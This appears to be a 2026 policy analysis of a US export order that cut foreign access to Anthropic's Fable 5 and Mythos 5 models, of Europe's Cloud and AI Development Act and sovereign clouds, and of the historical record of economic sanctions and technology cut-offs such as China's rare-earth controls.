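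Another argument is that giving a foreign company access to a model amounts to transferring the technology, because the company could extract the model's abilities by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the department to use this argument but doubts that it works, because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. The mere possibility of laborious extraction therefore hasn't counted as an export before.

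The department's guidance also counts against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control. In 2016 it said that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology was not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Members would have had little reason to pass it if they thought BIS already had that power, though Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt.

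The case for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign employees was stronger, since some of them may handle the weights directly. But Rozenshtein points out that excluding them could have removed some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Judging by the published arguments, the order's opponents have the better case about ordinary customers, but no court has ruled on the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down. The government lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

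An order that lasts 18 days can have its full effect before a judge considers whether it is lawful. The November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres does not settle the legal question either, because it controls only hardware.

### A security measure or a punishment?

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. An administration official told Axios the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

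These reasons are fairly consistent. If a hostile intelligence service could use the models to break into American networks, even a short pause would give defenders time to repair those networks. But the shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the Americans who were using it for such repairs.

Anthropic objected that the weakness was too minor to justify recalling the model. In later tests, the company found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do everything described in Amazon's report. If so, the order did not deny China those abilities, because Chinese users could already get them from a Chinese model. These tests come from the company with the most to lose, although more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The tests also don't resolve the government's larger worry about more serious weaknesses.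 Someone found a minor one within days of the release, and Anthropic itself expects that people will eventually find ways around safeguards that expose a much wider range of dangerous abilities.

Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. The company complained that officials had acted without a transparent process and had given it only spoken evidence of the weakness.

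Suspicions that the June order was retaliation stem from a dispute earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first American company it had given that label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities in the same way.

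However, the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious interest in seeing it punished. Officials were also worried about more than one company. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The government gave Anthropic an order instead, but Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request first.

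Judges have disagreed about the Pentagon's label. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that a federal judge had struck it down for violating the company's constitutional rights. In a parallel case, a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither case was about the export order, so the rulings don't explain why Lutnick signed it. The security worry was probably genuine, and the quarrel may have made it harder for the two sides to settle the matter before he sent the letter.

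### What users lost

Evidence of harm to users is thin. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies, but gave no figures. Legion, which sued over the order, claimed in its complaint that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Legion had reason to describe the damage in strong terms, because it had to show that the order hurt it.

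Most customers probably lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too little time to rebuild a business around it. Customers could return to the Anthropic models they had used the week before or switch to a competitor's. In the substitution formula, *s* was high for most of them. The same order would have been much more disruptive if it had applied to a model that hospitals or banks had used for two years.

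Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the order took it away days later. The EU lost a chance to look for flaws in its systems, but it had no working arrangement for the order to disrupt.

American partners began to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign partners waited longer. If Project Glasswing's members published how many flaws they repaired each week, researchers might be able to make a rough comparison of the two groups. However, the gap may have been too short to reveal much, and a foreign bank and an American software company were probably repairing different things.

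### Allies ask for a way back in

Group of Seven (G7) leaders met at Evian-les-Bains, France, within days of the shutdown. Allied leaders reportedly discussed a channel through which vetted governments and companies could regain access as trusted partners, and EU officials later asked for something similar. Chavez takes this as a sign that allies wanted access to American AI more than independence from it.

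Their requests probably had little effect on the order. The first trusted partners were all American, and when Lutnick lifted the restrictions four days later, he tied his decision to Anthropic's commitments. A permanent scheme would also have drawbacks for its members, who would depend on Washington continuing to trust them. Chatham House expects talk of such a scheme to make other countries more afraid of being left behind in cybersecurity.

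Chatham House also criticised the order for shutting out foreign AI safety institutes, which weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. The order covered staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, although the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

### Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act

Some European lawmakers called the shutdown a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the EU to secure its own AI. The EU's main proposal for doing so, a cloud and AI development act, predated the shutdown. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had recommended such an act in 2024. In December 2025 the European Parliament's researchers published a briefing on the forthcoming proposal (Marcelin (2025), in *Cloud and AI development act*). The European Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026, nine days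 before Lutnick's letter.

The order therefore cannot have prompted the Act. The sanctions on International Criminal Court officials probably did more to shape it. Propp (2026) writes in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that they became a symbol in Europe of the danger of relying on American suppliers. The Commission also had commercial reasons. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

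The Act would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance, each adding to the requirements of the one below. Public authorities, mainly those responsible for matters such as defence, policing, justice and border control, would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work.

| Level | Main requirement added | Commission's estimate of the share of public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company based in the EU, which may be an American subsidiary, keeps the data on servers there | About 70% |
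| 2 | The provider shows that no foreign state can reach the data or stop the service | About 20% |
| 3 | No foreign state or company controls the provider | Less than 10% |
| 4 | No foreign party controls the provider's components and products, and the service has the highest European security certification | About 1% |

American companies would have trouble from level 2 upwards, because they can't promise to disobey an American order. An authority could still use a provider that falls short of the required level if no adequate alternative exists. Providers from certain "associated" countries could also qualify for level 3, but only if those countries do not force companies to interrupt services, including through sanctions. The United States would probably not meet that condition.

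It is unclear whether the reserved contracts would be enough to build up European competitors. OVHcloud, a French provider, estimates that 15 per cent of Europe's public-sector purchasing must be closed to foreign competition for it to reach a competitive size. The Commission estimates that levels 3 and 4 together account for less than about 11 per cent of contracts, although sensitive contracts may be worth more than average.

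European critics doubt that the Act would reduce dependence on American technology. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, warned that the Act would increase it because most independent providers could not meet the conditions (Lauwereys, *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*, 2026). The digital-policy group Open Future judged in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the Act was more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up open European alternatives.

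The Act would also have done little for anyone who lost access to Mythos 5. It governs where public bodies buy computing services, and a European-owned data centre can't offer an American model that its maker is forbidden to supply. The Commission also wants to fund European research on advanced AI and triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which might eventually produce a substitute.

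None of this was law by mid-November 2026. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of the European Parliament were still arguing for the Act. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as a proposal.

Some governments have acted to limit their reliance on American technology companies, but the best-documented decisions have causes older than the June order. France has decided to move its national store of health data from Microsoft to a French provider, three years after its data protection authority and courts concluded that only Microsoft could host it. The Dutch government blocked an American company from buying the firm that runs the national digital identity system. Its stated concern was the CLOUD Act, an American law that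 can compel companies to hand over data held abroad, which is a different problem from losing a service. Propp reported both decisions less than two weeks after the June order, and neither has any evident connection with it.

### Sovereign clouds

American providers have tried to keep worried European customers by selling "sovereign" clouds, which give Europeans more control over the service. EU residents operate Amazon's version, and Amazon plans to restrict the work to EU citizens over time. Microsoft has promised European oversight and customer-held encryption keys, and says it will challenge any order to suspend its European operations. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to suspend those operations. Google offers several versions, and the strictest runs without any connection to outside networks.

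These arrangements might help a customer survive a cut-off for a time. A disconnected system keeps running when its maker withdraws, as SAP's programs did in Russian factories, and a copy of the code lets engineers maintain the software. But each product still contains American technology and will eventually need updates. According to Chavez, the arrangements can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give a local partner grounds to contest it, but they can't prevent one.

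They would have been even less useful in June. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and customers there lost access too. The order applied to the models themselves, so it made no difference who ran the data center or held the encryption keys. To keep using a model after such an order, a customer would need its own copy of the weights, which AI companies that sell access to their best models rarely provide.

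### Could Washington bind itself?

The United States has promised the United Arab Emirates that it can keep buying American AI chips as long as it observes agreed security terms. After a meeting in spring 2026, officials called this promise "ironclad". It predates the June order and covers chips but not models. Because it isn't a law, a later administration could drop it, though Chavez thinks breaking such a public promise would be politically damaging.

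Chavez proposes similar but broader commitments to allies and trusted partners. The government could cut them off only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or stealing a model's weights. It would normally give notice, name the legal power it was using and allow time to fix the problem. Essential public services such as health care would keep running even in an emergency. If the government restricted a whole model instead of a named party, it would have to explain why the order needed to be so broad and choose the narrowest restriction that would address the danger.

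He would begin by writing these terms into deals under the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to sales of American AI abroad, and later ask Congress to make them law. Without a law, the restraint would be much easier to remove than the government's power to cut off access. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, while the statutes that allow cut-offs remain in force until Congress repeals them. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to act, but he wants clear standards and a defined process for any government licensing of advanced AI models, whoever the customers are.

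It is unclear how much difference such rules would have made in June. The government regarded the weakness as an emergency, and Chavez's scheme allows faster action in emergencies. The requirement to choose the narrowest form might have spared British or French institutions, but only if Anthropic had been able to tell who its users were. Since then the government has widened its controls through the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

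Better identity checks would solve that problem, because a company that knew every customer's nationality could obey a narrow order and leave allies alone. But it could also cut off a single country without affecting Americans, much as SpaceX disconnected Russian troops in Ukraine while it kept serving the Ukrainian army. In June Americans lost the models along with everyone else, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. If only one foreign country lost access, Washington would have less reason to hesitate before giving such an order, or to lift it after 18 days.

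## Have cut-offs won concessions, and what have they cost the sender?

When Washington ordered Anthropic to keep two AI models from foreigners in June 2026, it asked no foreign government for a concession. Senders usually want one, and political scientists have counted for decades how often they get it. Most of their cases are trade embargoes, aid cuts and frozen assets rather than technology cut-offs, so the success rates they report are only a rough guide to what a government can gain by withholding chips or software.

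### How often do sanctions win concessions?

The best-known count of how often economic sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). They studied 174 cases from the First World War to 2000, splitting some into separate episodes where the target or the goal changed. They judged 70 of the resulting 204 episodes (34 per cent) at least partly successful.

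They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got the result it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and counted 9 or more as a success, so an episode needed at least a 3 on both. This standard is lenient, because they write that a product of 9 means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal the sender partly achieved.

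| Sender's goal | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| End to a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weaker armed forces in the target | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |

Friendly governments conceded more often than hostile ones. Hufbauer's 2014 essay *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* puts the success rate of sanctions at 46 per cent where relations had been cordial and 18 per cent where they had been antagonistic. When the United States acted alone, it succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970, but in only 11 of 54 between 1970 and 2014.

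Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study had found among 115 cases, and accepted five. He argued that the direct or indirect use of force had decided 18 of the others, that six were not economic sanctions, and that three were impossible to judge. In the remaining eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4 per cent.

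The two counts differ mainly because Pape asked whether sanctions can win a political concession on their own, while Hufbauer and his co-authors also credit sanctions that helped alongside diplomacy or military force. If a country gives up captured territory after a year of embargo and a month of bombing, Hufbauer's team may record a success where Pape records none. Pape's standard is more useful to a government that hopes to avoid using force, and Hufbauer's to one planning a wider campaign. Both counts depend on a scholar's opinion about why a government gave way. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, disputed Pape's recount, and he defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

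### Threats that succeed before a cut-off begins

Both counts draw mostly on sanctions that were imposed, which can make sanctions look less effective than they are. Suppose a government threatens 100 others with a cut-off, and 30 yield at once. It imposes the cut-off on the other 70, and 14 of those yield later. Counting only the imposed cut-offs gives a success rate of 20 per cent (14 in 70), because it leaves out the 30 targets most willing to concede. Counting every threat gives 44 per cent.

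Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued from game theory that most successful coercion should end before sanctions are imposed, because a target that would rather concede than suffer them has good reason to concede early. Nooruddin modelled the imposition and success of sanctions together and found that the unmeasured factors that lead a sender to impose sanctions also make them less likely to succeed.

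*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The success rate is 27 per cent if only cases in which the target gave in at least partly count as successes and unknown outcomes count as failures. It rises to 56 per cent if negotiated settlements also count as successes and unknown outcomes are excluded.

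If settlements count as successes, senders succeeded 576 times, and 262 of these successes came before any sanctions began. The other 314 came from 845 imposed sanctions, a success rate of 37 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for all cases. The difference is far smaller than in the invented example because more than half of the cases that ended at the threat stage brought the sender no recorded success. However, the researchers found their cases in newspapers and news archives, so they would have missed any threat that one government made and another obeyed in private.

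The data set's results also depend heavily on what counts as one case. Nearly half the cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape excludes. Another 71, or 5 per cent of the total, come from a single American policy. Between 2000 and 2005, the United States threatened countries that had joined the International Criminal Court and had not promised to exempt Americans from it.

Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021) used the same data in *Success of economic sanctions threats* and found that threats succeed more often when the target expects a higher economic cost. A threat to cut off supply at a chokepoint should therefore be more persuasive than an average threat, unless the target can make a similar threat in return.

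### Rare earths and chip-design software

China and the United States threatened each other with cut-offs in 2025. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule covered buyers in every country, and officials approved few applications at first. China's magnet exports fell to about 1,200 tonnes in May, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. The shortage led Ford to stop making its Explorer in Chicago for a week, and reportedly led Suzuki to pause production of the Swift in Japan.

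On 12 May the two governments agreed in Geneva to suspend most of their new tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to suspend its other countermeasures. American officials soon accused Beijing of holding back magnet licences. In late May BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA in private letters that they now needed licences to supply chip-design software to China. The three companies had more than 70 per cent of the Chinese market for these programs, which engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits and check them before manufacture. Synopsys halted sales in China and withdrew its financial forecast. Washington also held up aircraft-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics.

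Negotiators settled the dispute in London in June. China agreed to speed up licences for civilian buyers, and the United States agreed to lift its countermeasures. BIS withdrew the software letters in early July, about six weeks after sending the first of them, and China's magnet exports recovered to about 5,600 tonnes that month. Washington also decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, reversing a restriction that predated the software dispute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that this decision was part of the magnet deal.

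The Chinese measure hurt faster. Some carmakers ran out of magnets in less than two months, while chip designers could often keep working with the software they already had. Nobody can isolate what the software letters achieved, because the United States was also using tariffs, engine parts and ethane as leverage.

A second round began on 29 September, when BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced much wider controls, which Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms* describes as a reprisal. The new controls covered more rare earths and, for the first time, goods made abroad with Chinese material, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign chips. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and controls on "critical software" from 1 November.

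He met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October, and each side suspended its new rule for a year. According to Kharon, a sanctions research firm, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said openly that the United States was suspending its ownership rule "in return for" the Chinese suspension. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington also dropped the threatened tariff. The two governments published no joint text, as Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* points out, but their separate accounts largely agreed. Senders rarely name so plainly what they gave and what they got, so this is much better evidence of a bargain than most sanctions cases offer.

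| Measure | Sender | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | China | In force |
| Letters on chip-design software, May 2025 | United States | Withdrawn in July 2025 |
| Ownership rule, September 2025 | United States | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | China | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling certain critical minerals to the United States | China | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |

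The suspensions have lasted, but only through short extensions. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reported on 9 November that Beijing had added two months while it negotiated a broader trade deal. On 24 November, Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported a separate extension for minerals such as gallium and germanium. The April 2025 licensing requirements remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), so Chinese officials can still slow deliveries without announcing a new rule. China also kept its ban on supplying dual-use goods to the American military, as JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items* noted when the truce began.

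### Do mutual chokepoints deter?

In 2025 the United States and China restricted each other's supplies even though each could stop the other's factories. American officials had watched car plants run out of magnets in the spring, yet they issued the ownership rule in September. Chinese officials had seen Washington withhold design software, yet they announced far broader controls in October. Each government either misjudged how the other would respond or thought the move worth the risk.

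Since the truce, the United States and China have been more careful about sweeping measures but have continued to restrict individual companies. *Dueling lists* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes an exchange in June 2026. On 8 June the Pentagon added 65 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later China barred its public bodies from buying from 46 American companies in certain projects, which changed little because most of the 46 were already under Chinese restrictions. China also cut ten American companies off from its dual-use goods. The ten included MP Materials, which operates the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth, the two companies at the centre of American efforts to stop depending on Chinese magnets.

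The American rule on rented computing power was a larger step, and it took effect on 19 November 2026, ten days after China extended its suspension. That rule is hard to explain if Beijing's hold over rare earths deterred Washington from tightening chip controls in general. China nevertheless extended its suspension for critical minerals five days after the rule took effect. It may have judged the rule too minor to justify ending the truce, or it may still be preparing a response.

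The evidence suggests that mutual chokepoints can end an escalation quickly but don't reliably prevent one. The balance may not last, because each side is trying to remove the other's chokepoint while keeping its own. The United States is paying for mines and magnet plants, and Chinese companies are developing their own design software. Squire Patton Boggs observed in 2025 that the fixed end date of the American suspension could keep the ownership rule available as a bargaining tool. The end date of China's suspension could likewise keep its controls available.

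### What American suppliers lose

When a country imposes a cut-off, its own companies lose customers. Crosignani, Silva and colleagues, mostly economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts, studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. Together, these suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg puts the average loss at $857 million per supplier, which implies roughly 150 suppliers.

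The $130 billion reflects how investors expected the controls to affect profits over many years, rather than lost sales, and investors can be wrong. Outside events may also have affected share prices. For example, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods only days before BIS listed Huawei in May 2019. The later falls in profitability and employment are harder to explain as a brief panic among investors.

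Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that suppliers made up for the loss by finding customers at home or in allied countries. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* suggests this may be partly because foreign buyers avoid American suppliers for fear of future restrictions. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. In their draft on Chinese suppliers, Liu, Ruan and Zheng also found that American suppliers' share prices fell in the days around a listing. The American companies' revenue and staff numbers later shrank, and other inventors cited their patents less often. The drop in citations matters most for a policy meant to preserve a technological lead, because the lost Chinese revenue may have paid for research.

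Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, studied the controls that the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. They used records of individual export shipments, including the codes that officials use to decide which goods need a licence, to compare affected companies with unaffected ones. Affected companies became less likely to export the targeted goods to Russia. They also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and paid lower average wages.

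The fall in oil prices and the collapse of the rouble in 2014 would have reduced sales to Russia anyway, but they do not easily explain lower sales elsewhere. A more likely reason is that an exporter spreads the cost of staff, paperwork and production over all its foreign customers, so losing one market can make others less profitable. Basker and Kamal also found that the share of American exports subject to export controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so losses of this kind may affect more trade now than in 2014.

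Targets can retaliate against companies that had nothing to do with the original cut-off. In August 2014 Russia answered Western sanctions by banning many food imports. *Food Fight* (2025), another Census Bureau paper, found that the ban made American food exporters 30 percentage points less likely to sell the banned products to Russia. Exporters that had relied heavily on the Russian market were significantly less likely to survive.

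Rival suppliers in countries without the same controls may gain. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, compared monthly exports to China of goods used in chip production. American measures reduced American chip exports, while exports of chipmaking machines from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. Part of that gain may be temporary, because Chinese factories may have been stockpiling machines in the expectation that other governments would impose similar controls. The machines could still help China replace American chips.

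### Satellites without American parts

American satellite makers are the usual example of an industry damaged by its own government's controls. In the 1990s American companies often launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After some launches failed, Congress worried that American engineers investigating the causes had helped China improve its missiles. From March 1999 it regulated commercial satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

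Under these rules, a European company that put even one controlled American component in a satellite needed Washington's permission to export the satellite, and it would not get permission for a launch in China. The French manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by offering an "ITAR-free" satellite, and China launched several. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think-tank, says that the EU subsidised European component makers to replace American suppliers, and that smaller American suppliers left the business.

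The American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The whole fall cannot safely be attributed to the controls, because the comparison starts four years before they took effect. American companies had also benefited from large satellite-phone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, whose owners went bankrupt between 1999 and 2002, when the wider telecoms industry also crashed. Meanwhile, European manufacturers were merging into larger and stronger competitors. Operators typically order only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can change a country's share considerably.

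The recovery does not show how far the controls were to blame either. The American share returned to about 50 per cent, but the journal attributes this to policies that helped private space companies, not to changes in export control. Congress let the government relax the satellite rules in 2013, and the government took most commercial satellites off the weapons list the following year. A better test would compare buyers who wanted a Chinese launch with buyers who didn't. If American makers lost orders mainly from the first group, or if operators cited licensing delays when they chose a European satellite, the controls would deserve more of the blame.

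In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for export violations that included selling controlled parts as if they were uncontrolled. Some of those parts had gone into satellites that Thales sold as "ITAR-free", meaning free of such parts, and Thales gave up the product. European industry had wanted to escape American controls and had government money to help, but after more than a decade it still had not removed every American part. The controls probably cost American companies business, but they also kept Western satellites off Chinese rockets for years, which was one of their purposes.

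### Judging each cut-off by its aim

A cut-off meant to coerce succeeds only if the target does something it would not otherwise have done. The table applies this standard to cases where the sender wanted a fairly clear concession.

| Case | What the sender wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Siberian pipeline, 1981–82 | An end to martial law in Poland | Nothing before it lifted the sanctions |
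| Rocket engines for India, 1992–93 | Russia to withhold the know-how | Agreement, in return for space contracts |
| ZTE, 2018 | Obedience to export rules | A fine, new managers and outside monitoring |
| Japan's chemicals, 2019 | Probably, a change of course on forced-labour claims | A Korean compensation fund in 2023, under a new president |
| Intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 | Acceptance of a ceasefire proposal | Acceptance within a week |
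| China's rare earths, 2025 | Relief from tariffs and export controls | Partial relief from both |

The successful senders mostly asked for something the target could concede without serious harm, and they restored supplies afterwards. That fits the 51 per cent success rate that Hufbauer and colleagues found for modest goals. Pressure was not the only reason they succeeded, however, because Washington also offered Russia contracts and Ukraine had already proposed a narrower truce. The earlier sanctions on International Criminal Court officials seem to have failed, because Washington would have had less reason to sanction the whole court in October 2026 if they had worked.

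Cut-offs meant to deny technology should be judged differently, by how much later, weaker or more expensive the target's technology became, and whether that was worth the cost to the sender. Daniel Drezner, in an interview with EconoFact (2024), describes CoCom as a restriction with no real demand attached. It probably delayed some Soviet weapons, but nobody has measured by how much. India's long wait for a working rocket engine is a clearer success for denial, although the engine was of little use for missiles. The 2022 bans made Russia pay more for the components in its weapons but did not clearly reduce the supply. The June 2026 order may have denied China very little.

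The two aims can also conflict within a single measure. The ownership rule of September 2025 was meant to stop listed Chinese companies from buying American technology through their subsidiaries. Washington suspended the rule in exchange for relief from China's rare-earth controls, which counts as a bargaining success. But while the suspension lasts, many of those subsidiaries can buy American goods again, and Beijing has reason to expect that the next security control will also be negotiable.
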